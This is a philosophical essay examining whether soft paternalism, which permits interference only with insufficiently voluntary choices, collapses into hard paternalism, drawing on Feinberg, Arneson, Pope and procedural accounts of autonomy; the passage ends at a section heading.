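# The objection that soft paternalism collapses into hard paternalism

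## Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and the test of a voluntary choice

Paternalism is interference with a person, without her consent, for her own good. Familiar examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets, close a beach to swimmers when no lifeguard is on duty, or require a prescription for some medicines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, A acts paternalistically towards B when A interferes with B's liberty or autonomy, without B's consent, and only because A believes that this will improve B's welfare or otherwise promote B's interests, values or good. The state can do this, and so can a hospital, or a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife.

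Hardly anyone wants to forbid all interference of this kind, and soft paternalism is a common compromise. It holds that others may stop a person for her own good only if her choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism holds that they may sometimes stop a competent adult for her own good even when her choice is voluntary. Soft paternalism seems to let the state help someone who is confused or misinformed without giving it authority over someone who is merely foolish. Critics raise what may be called the collapse objection, that people judge a choice "not voluntary enough" because they have already judged it unwise, so soft paternalism is really a form of hard paternalism. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the test of voluntariness measures. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of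 that test.

Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, began from a conflict in ordinary opinion. The blunt doctrine that the state may look after adults as a parent looks after children struck him as preposterous. Yet he goes on to say in *Social Philosophy*, which reprints the essay, that rejecting the doctrine entirely would mean rejecting a good deal of settled law. A victim's consent does not excuse maiming or killing, and no court will enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. The difficulty is to accept such rules without also banning whiskey, cigarettes and fried foods. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, returned to the problem at book length, with detailed treatments of voluntariness, consent, coercion and incapacity. In the acknowledgements he describes the 1971 essay as "entirely recast", with only several paragraphs intact.

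The problem concerns self-regarding choices, whose direct effects fall on the chooser's own interests. Feinberg assumed that one can tell these choices apart from others. He conceded that if one cannot, there is no interesting question about paternalism, because the state could defend every restriction as protecting other people.

### Three positions and an awkward label

The 1971 essay concludes that the state may prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates temporary intervention with a man who is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and whom nobody present can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist may hold him back by force until someone finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he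 does know and wants to die, the soft paternalist has to let him proceed, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

Richard Arneson, a critic who holds that the arguments against hard paternalism all fail, quotes the later definition from *Harm to Self* in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. On this definition, hard paternalism accepts the protection of competent adults from harm as a reason for criminal legislation, even when they do not want the law's help and their choices are "fully voluntary". A hard paternalist need not favour every law that would do people good, because she holds only that this reason always has some weight, not that it is always strong enough to justify a law.

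Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism is paternalism in any clear sense, and he preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist. He argued that a nonvoluntary choice is not genuinely anyone's choice, so protecting a person from it is much like protecting her from what a stranger might do to her. "Soft paternalism" and "soft antipaternalism" are two names for one position, the first referring to the interference it permits and the second to the interference it rules out. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on how to define these terms, sees some merit in Feinberg's concern but still counts soft paternalism as a limit on liberty. The man who is physically prevented from stepping onto the bridge loses liberty, even if he loses no autonomy.

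Many writers say "weak" and "strong" where others say "soft" and "hard", and Feinberg himself wrote of "paternalism of the strong kind" in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak" and "strong" for a separate contrast. There, a weak paternalist corrects only the means by which a person pursues her own ends, as when the law makes someone who really prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt, while a strong paternalist is willing to overrule the ends themselves.

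Hard antipaternalism permits less interference than Feinberg's soft paternalism. It holds that nobody may ever stop a competent, uncoerced adult for her own good, however poorly she has deliberated. The two views differ because, under soft paternalism, voluntariness matters as well as competence. Competence, in Arneson's account of Feinberg, is a minimum level of ability that a person either reaches or does not, though extreme drunkenness can temporarily take her below it. Voluntariness is a feature of a particular choice. A soft paternalist may therefore stop a competent woman who chooses in a rage or on a false belief, whereas a hard antipaternalist may not. Feinberg gave hard antipaternalism little attention, too little in Arneson's opinion.

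### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Feinberg was refining John Stuart Mill's position. In *On Liberty*, Mill would let an officer seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once warned, he may cross. Mill also made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. Feinberg turned these exceptions into a scale, and thought the resulting form of paternalism was mild enough for Mill to accept. Arneson's earlier *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) disagreed, calling it "a very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill had meant to assert.

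At the top of the scale stands the fully voluntary choice. A person assumes a risk in a fully voluntary way, on the 1971 account, when she knows all the relevant facts and contingencies and acts under no coercive pressure or compulsion. Her choice falls short to whatever extent any of the following is present:

- neurotic compulsion
- misinformation
- excitement or impetuousness
- clouded judgement, for instance from alcohol
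- immature or defective faculties of reasoning

Movements that are hardly choices at all, such as reeling from a blow, are at the bottom of Feinberg's scale of voluntariness. So are acts in which ignorance makes a person do something other than what she means to do. Feinberg's example is a man who mistakes arsenic for table salt and sprinkles it on his scrambled eggs. Most harmful choices, like most choices of any kind, fall between the bottom and the top of the scale. Feinberg added in a note that his "voluntary" is close to what Aristotle called "deliberate choice", which is more demanding than doing something on purpose.

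The 1986 account, as Arneson summarises it, covers similar ground. A choice is less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under coercion or duress, because of a mistake about a material fact, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, through faulty reasoning, or without careful consideration. On their face, these conditions all concern how the person came to choose, not what she chose. They also concern her condition at the time of choosing. Suppose young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing quite well that older smokers tend to regret having started. On this view, their later regret does not make the original choice less voluntary.

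Since voluntariness comes in degrees, the test needs a level at which protection begins. The 1971 essay refers only to conduct that is "substantially nonvoluntary". *Harm to Self* replaces this fixed level with a requirement that the choice be voluntary enough, which becomes stricter as the harm becomes graver, more likely or harder to reverse. A tipsy, impulsive decision might be voluntary enough for a bad haircut but not nearly voluntary enough for an amputation.

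Lack of voluntariness is not enough to justify interference either. Feinberg saw no reason to stop a drunkard, an excited person or a child from crossing a perfectly safe street on the way home, though each is in a condition that makes choices less voluntary. Even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous. The soft paternalist must therefore show both that there is good reason to think a choice dangerous and that it is not voluntary enough to be protected.

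### Unreasonable risks, voluntarily taken

Danger needs some analysis of its own, because people run risks all the time and often with good reason. Feinberg separated harm that a person brings about directly, as when a man who dislikes the sight of his left hand chops it off, from harm that she merely makes more likely in the course of doing something else, as smokers and fast drivers do. For the risky cases he borrowed five considerations from a 1915 article on negligence by Henry Terry. A person with time to deliberate should ask:

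1. how probable it is that the action will harm her;
2. how serious that harm would be;
3. how probable it is that the action will achieve the goal for which she takes the risk;
4. how much that goal is worth to her;
5. how necessary the risk is, which depends on whether she has a less risky way to the same goal.

A risk is less reasonable the greater the first two factors are, and more reasonable the greater the other three are. Driving at sixty miles an hour through a twenty-mile zone to be on time for a party is unreasonable, while driving at fifty to get a pregnant wife to the maternity ward may not be. The cautious option is not always the more reasonable one, since a man with heart disease may do better, by his own standards, to keep working at something important than to gain a few more years by being inactive.

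That last case shows why the fourth consideration is hard to assess. Doctors and statisticians can estimate probabilities and can say something about the seriousness of an injury, but how much a goal is worth to someone is, in Feinberg's phrase, an "intimately personal factor". Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risk is sensible. So Feinberg let the state act on the ground of risk only when the risk is both extreme and manifestly unreasonable in the components an outsider can assess objectively.

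Feinberg held that a person can voluntarily run a manifestly unreasonable risk, and the whole dispute depends on this claim. If the unreasonableness of a choice were itself a defect of voluntariness, like drunkenness or a false belief, then judging a choice unwise would be enough to judge it "not voluntary enough", and the test of voluntariness would be redundant.

He had more than one reason for separating the reasonableness of a risk from the voluntariness of the choice to take it. The simplest is that they are different judgments. We judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing what the person stands to lose with what she stands to gain, whereas her choice is voluntary if she knew what she was doing and nothing was forcing her or clouding her mind. On his account, an official tribunal looking into a dangerous choice should determine "whether the choice really is his", not whether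 it is wise or worthy.

Feinberg gave another reason in a footnote that appears in the original article but not in the reprint. He wrote that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people judge unreasonable, just as great philosophers can hold doctrines that other philosophers find unreasonable. One unreasonable desire is therefore hardly strong evidence that a person is irrational in general. This still allows that some choices are strange enough to be presumed not voluntary, and Feinberg accepted such a presumption, provided that evidence could rebut it.

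Both reasons rest on the view that a person's life is his own business. In the passages Arneson quotes from *Harm to Self*, someone who rashly endangers his life is endangering something that belongs only to him, and for that reason alone the decision is his, "for better or worse". This right would be worth very little if it covered only sensible decisions.

### The man who asks for a harmful drug

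Feinberg tested the standard on three versions of a short scene. Mr Roe asks Dr Doe to prescribe him drug X, and Dr Doe refuses because it would physically harm Roe. The versions differ mainly in what Roe says next.

In the first version, Roe replies that the doctor is mistaken and that the drug will not harm him. Feinberg concludes that the state rightly backs the doctor. Whether a drug is harmful is a technical question on which the law defers to experts, so the law presumes that the layman is wrong. If Roe takes the drug anyway, he has not voluntarily chosen to swallow a substance that will injure him, because he does not believe that it will. The state protects him from his ignorance without interfering with his free choices. Pope gives a simpler example with the same structure. If you are about to eat an apple that only I know is poisoned, I may stop you, since you want to eat an apple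 but not a poisoned one. A hard antipaternalist would presumably have to let Roe have the drug, since he is competent, uncoerced and merely mistaken.

The second Roe agrees with the doctor that the drug will harm him, and wants it for that reason. He has no false beliefs about the drug, so the reasoning of the first case does not apply. Feinberg still allowed the state to restrain him at first. He said that the overwhelming majority of choices to injure oneself for the sake of the injury are not fully voluntary, and that the oddness of this choice supports a reasonable presumption that Roe has lost the full use of his powers of reflection. If no further evidence of derangement, illness, severe depression or unsettling excitement appears, and Roe can convince an objective panel that his choice is voluntary (which Feinberg called an "unlikely event!"), then under Feinberg's standard the state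 may no longer stop him from harming himself.

In the third version, the doctor says only that the drug is very likely to do harm, and Roe answers that he does not care, because he expects so much pleasure first that the risk is well worth running. Feinberg found this the most troublesome of the three versions. The choice is not irrational on its face, and it may express a considered hedonism, a principled choice of an intensely pleasurable life even if it is short. The state can hardly declare such a conviction unsound or "sick" without taking on powers it will inevitably misuse.

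Feinberg's verdict depends on the drug, even though Roe's words stay the same. If drug X is known to give an hour's mild euphoria and then an immediate, violently painful death, the risk seems so unreasonable that there is a strong presumption that Roe's choice is not voluntary, and the case is much like the second. If the drug is harmful in the way nicotine is, with a grave risk of lung cancer or heart disease after twenty or thirty years of heavy use, taking it may still be unreasonable, but that is not strong evidence that Roe's choice is involuntary. Many normal, rational people knowingly run the risks of smoking for the pleasure of it. Feinberg thought the state should constantly confront such people with the medical facts, so that their choice is informed, and might even use taxes and persuasion to discourage the habit. Arneson points out that Feinberg's later treatise leaves the same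 room for paternalistic taxes, and that its absolute ban applies to criminal prohibition. Feinberg rejected outright prohibition of such a drug as hard paternalism, because the state would be telling someone who takes the risk knowingly and voluntarily that his judgement of what is worthwhile is less reasonable than its own, and that he may not act on it for that reason.

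## The objection that "not voluntary enough" means "unwise"

Feinberg presumed that Roe's choice was involuntary when the drug was quickly fatal but not when it worked like nicotine, although Roe's answer was the same. A critic may suspect that Feinberg is really judging the bargain and then describing the result as a fact about Roe. The collapse objection turns this suspicion into an argument against soft paternalism in general:

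1. Soft paternalism is distinct from hard paternalism only if people can judge whether a choice is voluntary enough independently of whether it is wise.
2. People cannot judge this independently.
3. Therefore, soft paternalism is not distinct from hard paternalism.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep soft paternalism as a separate view has to reject one of the premises. Premise 1 has a good deal in its favour. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill that uses "weak" and "strong" for "soft" and "hard", separates the "decision-aspect" of a person's conduct, which covers anything that impairs her decision, from its "consequence-aspect", which covers the harm the act will do her. A soft paternalist must find something wrong in both, but the requirement of an impaired decision adds nothing if the harm alone is enough to show the impairment. Most opponents of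 paternalism need that requirement to add something, and in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, Hanna (2018) concludes that the distinction is crucial to their views and yet "surprisingly difficult to draw in a satisfying way".

Soft paternalists openly make danger one of their two conditions for intervening, so it is not enough for the critic to show that they consider harm. She must argue that their test of voluntariness also relies on a judgment about the person's good.

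Premise 2 is harder to assess because "independently" is ambiguous. Soft paternalists hold that others may stop a dangerous choice for the chooser's own good only if the choice's degree of voluntariness, *v*, is less than *t*, the degree that protects a choice from interference. The judgment that a choice is unwise could enter this rule through the definition of *v* (the definition version of the objection), the evidence people use to estimate *v* (the evidence version), or the level of *t* (the bar version).

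### The definition version

According to the definition version, part of what makes a choice voluntary is that it is a good one. "Clouded judgement" and "defective faculties of reasoning" are the items on Feinberg's list that most obviously seem to include this requirement, because we can't call reasoning defective without some idea of good reasoning. Suppose that idea includes giving one's health its proper weight. A man who cares little about his health and a great deal about his pleasures would then be reasoning badly for that reason alone. The hedonistic Roe would fail the test of voluntariness however calm and well informed he was.

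If the whole definition of voluntariness worked this way, a choice would have to be wise to be voluntary. No choice could then be both voluntary and unwise, so hard and soft paternalists would have nothing to disagree about and the collapse would be complete. This is the only version of the objection in which "not voluntary enough" means "unwise".

Some of the definition's conditions look more neutral than others, however. Whether a robber was pointing a gun at someone, or whether a man knew that the white powder was arsenic, does not seem to depend on anybody's view of how to live. If only the condition about reasoning contains a standard of good choice, soft paternalism collapses into hard paternalism only in the cases that depend on that condition.

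It also matters whose standard the definition contains. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes paternalism that corrects a person's judgments by a standard internal to her own evaluative point of view from paternalism that uses a wholly external standard. The man with the arsenic made a mistake by his own standard, since he wanted salt on his eggs. Arneson observes that mistakes of fact can also sustain a person's basic desires, so that she would stop wanting something for its own sake if she learned the truth. Under Feinberg's rule, others could restrain her until they had corrected the false belief. Arneson thinks this takes Feinberg some way towards an informed-desire account, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew the facts.

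A test of this kind relies on the chooser's own values. Soft paternalism fully collapses into hard paternalism only if the standard is external, so that a choice fails the test because an observer thinks it bad for the chooser. The line between internal and external standards is not perfectly clean, because Ben-Moshe's internal standard includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self, and an observer describing that self can easily include his own opinions.

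### The evidence version

A critic might grant that "voluntary" does not mean "wise" but still object that people who apply the test have little evidence except how bad the choice is. Feinberg's presumption about the Roe who wants to be injured rests on this kind of evidence.

This supports the conclusion of the numbered argument only if premise 1 means that, for soft paternalism to be distinct, people must be able to tell whether a choice is voluntary without considering whether it is wise. Read that way, the premise is false. One fact can be evidence for another without being the same fact. A doctor who suspects an infection because her patient has a fever has not confused fever with infection, and she will change her mind if the tests come back clear. Likewise, if Roe persuades the panel that his choice is voluntary, Feinberg has to let him have the drug, while a hard paternalist may still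 refuse. The two views therefore differ in practice as well as in meaning, so long as people like Roe have a real chance of persuading the panel.

Suppose they have no such chance, because officials treat every reason Roe gives as a further symptom. Soft paternalist officials would then stop the same people as hard paternalist officials and merely record a different ground. Begon gives a similar warning in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, a 2016 survey. People who mistrust certain groups, or those inclined to make certain choices, may assume without warrant that the choices are not voluntary, and soft paternalism then becomes a pretext for overriding voluntary choices. This would be a serious fault in how people practise soft paternalism, and perhaps a good reason not to trust a state with it, but it would not show that the two doctrines are the same.

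There is some reason to expect officials to make this mistake. The Victorian Web discusses the common argument that the risk of mountaineering may be proportionate to its benefits while the risk of driving without a seat belt is not. We admire people who climb dangerous mountains, so we readily believe that the climb is worth the risk to them. When we disapprove of an activity or cannot see its appeal, we tend to think that the person gets little out of it. The passage is a criticism of hard paternalism, but an official estimating voluntariness is liable to the same habit. He will more readily believe that a climber has thought things through than that a driver who hates seat belts has.

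Even a rebuttable presumption burdens people who want unusual and dangerous things. Soft paternalists may hold them back while checking whether their choices are voluntary, so they will face delays and questions that people with ordinary wishes don't, even if they pass the test every time.

### The bar version

The remaining version of the objection concerns how voluntary a choice must be. Feinberg openly let the required level rise with the harm, so critics do not have to uncover a hidden judgment. In the terms of the rule, *v* may be the same for a tipsy decision to have a haircut as for one to have an amputation, but *t* is higher for the amputation.

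*A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) cites Dan Brock's criticism that Feinberg's theory requires "a balancing of respecting an individual's autonomy against protecting his good". This is awkward for Feinberg, who denied in *Harm to Self* that he was balancing anything. He treated autonomy as "a moral trump card" and held that even a minor interference with a person's sovereignty over her own life violated it.

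Feinberg might answer that the sliding bar for voluntariness marks the boundary of what autonomy protects, and that autonomy always takes priority within that boundary. But this may only be another way of describing the balancing. In an earlier volume of his treatise, quoted by Pope, Feinberg compares balancing with drawing boundaries and concludes that "the actual models of reasoning are the same". By the final volume, in 1988, he had conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy. Pope treats this as a retraction of the absolute view.

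If the bar version is correct, as it seems to be, then a judgment about a person's good helps to determine whether others must respect her choice. This is a real concession to hard paternalism, but soft paternalism does not collapse into it, because a fully voluntary choice clears the bar however terrible the outcome, provided that the bar never rises above full voluntariness. The two views would coincide only for harms so grave that no actual person could clear the bar. When Feinberg imagined Roe convincing the panel, he put an exclamation mark after "unlikely event", which suggests that he expected very few people to clear it in the worst cases.

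Taking harm out of the rule would avoid some disputes. Begon points out that people disagree about what counts as harming oneself, with cosmetic surgery as an example, and about how much risk should trigger interference. They might disagree, for instance, about whether riding a motorcycle is risky enough, or only riding one without a helmet, or only doing so drunk. Begon discusses Steven Wall's proposal that libertarians should protect people's control over their autonomous choices. Because it doesn't mention harm, the proposal would permit interference with any non-autonomous choice, including trivial ones. A person's rights over a choice could instead grow stronger as the choice becomes more autonomous, but somebody would still have to decide where on the scale strong protection begins. Begon adds that deciding this may itself be paternalist.

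### What Arneson argued in 1980 and in 2005

Arneson has criticised soft paternalism from both directions. In 1980 he thought it allowed too much interference. *Mill versus Paternalism* defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism against two recent alternatives, from Feinberg's 1971 essay and Gerald Dworkin's article "Paternalism". Dworkin had concluded, roughly, that restrictions on liberty may be justified if they improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Arneson tried to show that Mill's principle, on its best interpretation, could meet its critics' objections and was in any case more appealing than their alternatives.

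According to a machine-written abstract of *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson argued that defences of paternalism based on a strict standard of voluntariness often conflate voluntary choice with rational choice, and so authorise interference whenever someone acts against her own best interests. This is close to the collapse objection. The abstract also attributes to him the view that an impulsive or irrational act may express a person's settled character. The abstract is unsigned and is weak evidence of Arneson's exact wording, but he certainly makes the point about character in his 2005 essay on Feinberg. There he imagines a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The man may be acting entirely in character, and may identify with being the sort of person who decides this way, even if things turn out badly.

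"Rational" can describe how someone chooses or what she chooses, and the charge is much stronger in the first sense. Feinberg's 1971 standard was close to Aristotle's "deliberate choice", so the impulsive racer falls well short of it. Suppose another driver calmly considers the same race for a week and then enters it. His choice is just as foolish, but by Feinberg's standard it is far more voluntary. The standard favours people who deliberate over people who do not, and someone who values spontaneity has good reason to resent this. But Feinberg's treatment of informed smokers shows that he did not count every choice against a person's best interests as insufficiently voluntary. To show that an overly strict standardTURNS soft paternalism into hard paternalism, a critic would have to add that foolish choices always count as badly deliberated, which is the definition version of the objection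 again.

By 2005 Arneson had changed his mind. He wrote in a note that in the 1980 article he had tried, "not very consistently or successfully", to defend something close to hard antipaternalism. He now held that no case against hard paternalism succeeds, partly because banning it favours people who are good at choosing over people who are not. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005), a reply on Feinberg's behalf, calls this verdict "especially dire" because of Arneson's earlier position.

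Arneson's 2005 essay makes a different argument from the collapse objection. Its most memorable case is the Pouting Young Adult, a man called Tom who wants to kill himself after a disappointment, such as losing a job he coveted or learning that someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom is neither ill nor deceived, and he knows that he would get over it. Arneson argues that Feinberg has to grant Tom a moral right to kill himself, and finds this conclusion very hard to accept.

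Feinberg could have escaped the problem by saying that nobody could voluntarily make such a foolish choice, since a soft paternalist may stop an involuntary suicide. Arneson, who writes that "voluntariness is not reasonableness", praises him for refusing to "play fast and loose" with the notion of voluntary choice. Feinberg had discussed a rather similar case and called it the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal. Arneson's criticism depends on the collapse objection being false of Feinberg, at least in the definition version, because Tom is a counterexample only if his choice can be both voluntary and foolish.

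Arneson objects that voluntariness matters less morally than soft paternalists think. They think it makes all the difference whether a disastrous choice falls just below the required level of voluntariness or just above it. But a lucky person may have a splendid life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, and an unlucky person may ruin her life through a series of highly voluntary choices. Arneson considers defining perfect voluntariness so that no perfectly voluntary choice could go against true values. He replies that so high a standard would trivialise soft paternalism as an account of self-determination, and that Feinberg knew this. So a soft paternalist who raises the standard to deal with Tom will cause the collapse she wanted to avoid.

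### Why opponents on both sides can use the objection

Showing that soft paternalism is really hard paternalism doesn't settle whether hard paternalism is acceptable. A hard antipaternalist can conclude that both are wrong and that we should stop interfering with competent adults who are under no coercion. A hard paternalist can argue that nearly everyone accepts some soft paternalist interference, so we should admit that it is hard paternalism and discuss which harms are bad enough to justify it. Pope defends hard paternalism and accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover it. Silver, a writer Pope quotes, bluntly says that we can either deny that others ought to respect a competent person's wishes or redefine "competency" so that even autonomous people count as incompetent.

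Arneson describes the soft paternalist as "fighting a war on two fronts". She cannot criticize the hard antipaternalist for leaving people free to ruin themselves, because she does the same when they choose voluntarily enough. Nor can she simply appeal to personal sovereignty, which Feinberg modelled on the sovereignty of nations. A sovereign nation is entitled to base its policies on delusions, and nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico merely because the Mexican government had adopted policies based on demonstrably false claims. The hard antipaternalist asks why a person's sovereignty should depend on her getting the facts right. Against the hard paternalist, the soft paternalist cannot present self-determination as absolute, because she has just defended limits on it.

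The collapse objection creates a problem for each opponent of soft paternalism who uses it. The hard paternalist loses the Pouting Young Adult as a counterexample, because if a choice had to be wise to be voluntary, soft paternalists could stop Tom as well. The hard antipaternalist has trouble applying the objection to Mill's unsafe bridge, because an officer can establish that the man does not know about the danger without forming any opinion about how he should live. To count the officer's interference as hard paternalism, the critic has to show that finding the man ignorant of the danger already involves a judgment about his good.

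## Whether voluntariness can be defined without judging the choice

Mill's officer only has to find out what the man believes about the bridge. Several of Feinberg's other conditions for voluntariness are harder to apply without judging the choice. If we say that a woman was too upset to choose, or that she reasoned badly, we are comparing her with someone who chose properly, and the critic suspects that "properly" means "as we would have chosen". The suspicion may be right about some conditions and wrong about others, so each should be examined separately.

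### Coercion and mistakes of fact

The critic's objection is weakest for coercion. A robber's gun makes a man's surrender of his wallet involuntary whether or not he would be better off without the money. Borderline cases do involve moral judgments. Suppose a mine owner offers dangerous work to a destitute man who cannot afford to refuse. People who disagree about whether this is coercion or only a hard bargain probably disagree about what the owner owes to the poor. That moral question is about how others may treat the man, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether mining is good for him.

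Factual mistakes are less simple, because everyone is ignorant of countless facts about everything she does. Feinberg counted a mistake only if it concerned a fact material to the decision. One test treats a fact as material if knowing it would have changed the chooser's decision. The man with the arsenic would have put the shaker down had he known what was in it, and we can say this from his preferences without judging them. The other test treats a fact as material if a sensible person would want to know it, which brings in the observer's priorities. A sensible person might insist on knowing the life expectancy of smokers at seventy, but the figures would not matter to someone who does not care about living past sixty.

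Defining voluntariness also requires deciding how well a person must understand the facts. Gerald Dworkin, according to MIT course notes on paternalism, contrasted two people who refuse to wear a seat belt. One fully appreciates the risk and values convenience above anything else, and a seat-belt law cannot be justified in her case. The other does not fully appreciate how badly she might be hurt. If "appreciate" means knowing the danger and believing that it applies to oneself, the contrast is neutral. If it means giving the danger the weight it deserves, the first driver could hardly exist, because her preference for convenience would itself show that she had not appreciated the risk. An examiner who is sure that a choice is bad can keep explaining until the person changes her mind, and treat all her earlier answers as failures to understand. The test stays neutral only if she can pass it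 without agreeing with the examiner, for instance by stating the odds correctly and describing what the injury would do to her life.

Correcting a person's factual beliefs can also remove one of her basic desires, if it was what Arneson calls a "false desire". Imagine a man who wants to swim a dangerous strait for its own sake, and has wanted to ever since he heard that his grandfather did it. In fact the grandfather couldn't swim. If the man would lose the desire on learning this, others may hold him back until they have told him. They are then interfering with one of his ends, but the standard is still his own, since it depends on what he would want if he knew the truth. If he learns it and still wants to swim, they have to let him.

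The worry is that many of people's deepest desires rest on beliefs that somebody thinks are false. A pilgrim who fasts to the point of danger because God requires it might well eat if she lost her faith. Feinberg's condition covers only empirical facts, so it should not let officials judge her religious beliefs. The condition does apply when Roe insists that drug X is harmless, because he disputes a point on which the law can defer to experts.

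### Disturbed emotion and faulty reasoning

Feinberg's condition about disturbed emotion is sometimes easy to check. A panicking patient may not take in what her doctor says, or may quickly forget it, and the doctor can find out by asking her to repeat it. But emotions also change how much things matter to people. Grief can make a man indifferent to a promotion he badly wanted last month, and new love can make a woman give up a city she adored. Neither has missed any information. If we say that grief distorts his choice but love doesn't distort hers, the most obvious reason is that we think grief leads people to choose worse things.

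Severe depression makes this difficulty serious. Freyenhagen and O'Shea (2013) point out in *Hidden Substance* that it can interfere with a decision even when the person fully understands the choice, through "stifling negativity or impassive indifference towards future possibilities". A soft paternalist might say that an emotion distorts a choice if the emotion is temporary and the person would choose differently without it. This test works for a brief rage but less well for a depression that has lasted for years. It also assumes that a person's calm choices represent her better than her passionate ones.

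"Faulty reasoning" can mean bad inference or a bad weighting of goods. A gambler who thinks red is due because black has come up five times has made a mistake about probability, and we can say so without judging whether gambling is good for him. A smoker who gives today's pleasure far more weight than his health at sixty has not made that sort of mistake. The condition is neutral about the choice only if it covers inference and not weighting.

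Psychiatric diagnosis sometimes involves judging a person's choices. Freyenhagen and O'Shea quote the World Health Organization's criteria for anankastic personality disorder, a pattern of rigidity and excessive caution, which include "undue preoccupation with productivity to the exclusion of pleasure and interpersonal relationships". Feinberg's man with heart disease, who would rather keep working at something important than gain a few inactive years, might also be preoccupied with productivity. Whether his preoccupation is undue depends on what the work is worth, which we can't determine by checking his inferences.

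### The impetuous driver

Feinberg called nonvoluntary choices "the genuine choices of no one at all", a phrase Arneson quotes. Suppose that Arneson's impetuous driver on the foggy road has tried for years to live up to an ideal of himself as wild and crazy, and that the road is empty, so he endangers only himself. It seems plainly false that nobody made this choice. If others try to stop him, he may well tell them indignantly that it is his life and no one else's.

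Feinberg could drop the phrase, keep the condition, and say that the driver's choice is his own but less voluntary than it might be, for lack of reflection. He would then have to explain why the lack of reflection weakens the driver's claim to be left alone. If reflection matters because it is usually a sign that a choice represents the person, that reason does not apply to the driver, whose choice represents him without it. If it matters because people who deliberate lead better lives, the soft paternalist is enforcing a view of the good life on a man who rejects it. Freyenhagen similarly objects in *Autonomy's Substance* that requiring people to weigh all the relevant information before every decision would impose "the examined way of life" on them.

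The driver's case does not show that we should protect every snap decision. A normally careful man might race down the same road after a quarrel and be horrified the next morning. The two men differ in character, which suggests that a soft paternalist should care about settled values and treat reflection as a sign of them. Feinberg's 1971 essay provides some support for this. In a passage Ben-Moshe quotes, Feinberg says that deliberately chosen actions express a person's "settled values and preferences".

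But as Arneson notes, people sometimes act voluntarily against their settled values, and a convert has to. Freyenhagen gives the example of Paul, whose decisions may be inconsistent with the outlook he had as Saul and still be just as autonomous. In one respect, though, this condition is more even-handed than critics might expect, because it can also count against a choice that most doctors would welcome. Ben-Moshe imagines a Jehovah's Witness who suddenly agrees to accept blood products, and thinks that because the choice is uncharacteristic, we have some reason to question whether it is fully autonomous. Doctors would seldom look into it, because soft paternalism also requires that a choice be dangerous, and doctors do not regard accepting blood as the spiritual danger the patient previously saw in it. The bias in that case comes from the danger condition, not from the definition of voluntariness.

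### Procedural accounts of autonomy

Philosophers who want to keep the observer's values out of autonomy usually define it by the structure or history of a person's desires, whatever those desires are for. For Harry Frankfurt, it matters whether a person endorses her desires at a higher level, so an addict who is content to be moved by his desire for the drug differs from one who hates wanting it. Gerald Dworkin requires an ability to reflect critically on one's desires, together with "procedural independence", which rules out manipulation and coercive persuasion. John Christman requires only that a person would not feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it, and that her desires and beliefs contain no manifest inconsistency, meaning a conflict she could easily bring to mind and recognise. Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person can therefore be, in words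 Freyenhagen quotes, "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner".

This is a good answer to the critic. The impetuous driver passes Christman's test, because the test doesn't require him to actually reflect, and he would be delighted with himself if he did. The version of Roe who wants drug X because it will injure him may pass too. An official applying these tests asks whether Roe endorses the desire, whether someone planted it in him, and whether he would disown it if he saw where it came from. He fails if his urge to hurt himself disgusts him, but the official doesn't need to ask whether an injury could be worth wanting.

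If Roe wants the drug for pleasure and is a hedonist by conviction, his choice is voluntary under a procedural definition, whether the drug kills quickly or works like nicotine. The drug's deadliness may lead others to require a higher level of voluntariness or to look harder for signs of trouble, but it cannot make the choice less voluntary.

Procedural accounts have the most trouble with the case Feinberg found easiest. In this case, Roe wants a drug that he mistakenly thinks is harmless, and he is content to want it. Nobody has manipulated him, and his beliefs are consistent. He passes every test unless reflecting on the origin of his desire happens to expose the error, yet Feinberg would have the state stop him. A soft paternalist who adopts a procedural account therefore still needs a separate condition about true belief.

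A soft paternalist can define voluntariness without judging the choice by separating mistakes of fact from mistakes of value, as Gerald Dworkin does when he distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. Ben-Moshe also cites Sarah Conly, who defends paternalism but would interfere only where people choose means that will not achieve their own ultimate ends. On this approach officials may stop the misinformed Roe but must leave the other two alone, however strange or reckless they seem. These verdicts are clear, but perhaps wrong for the Roe who wants to be injured. Feinberg wanted to know whether severe depression lay behind that wish, and a depressed man may have all his facts right. The soft paternalist therefore needs both the condition about facts, to identify the misinformed Roe, and the procedural tests, to identify a Roe whose depression has given him desires he would disown.

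### Judging a choice by the chooser's own values

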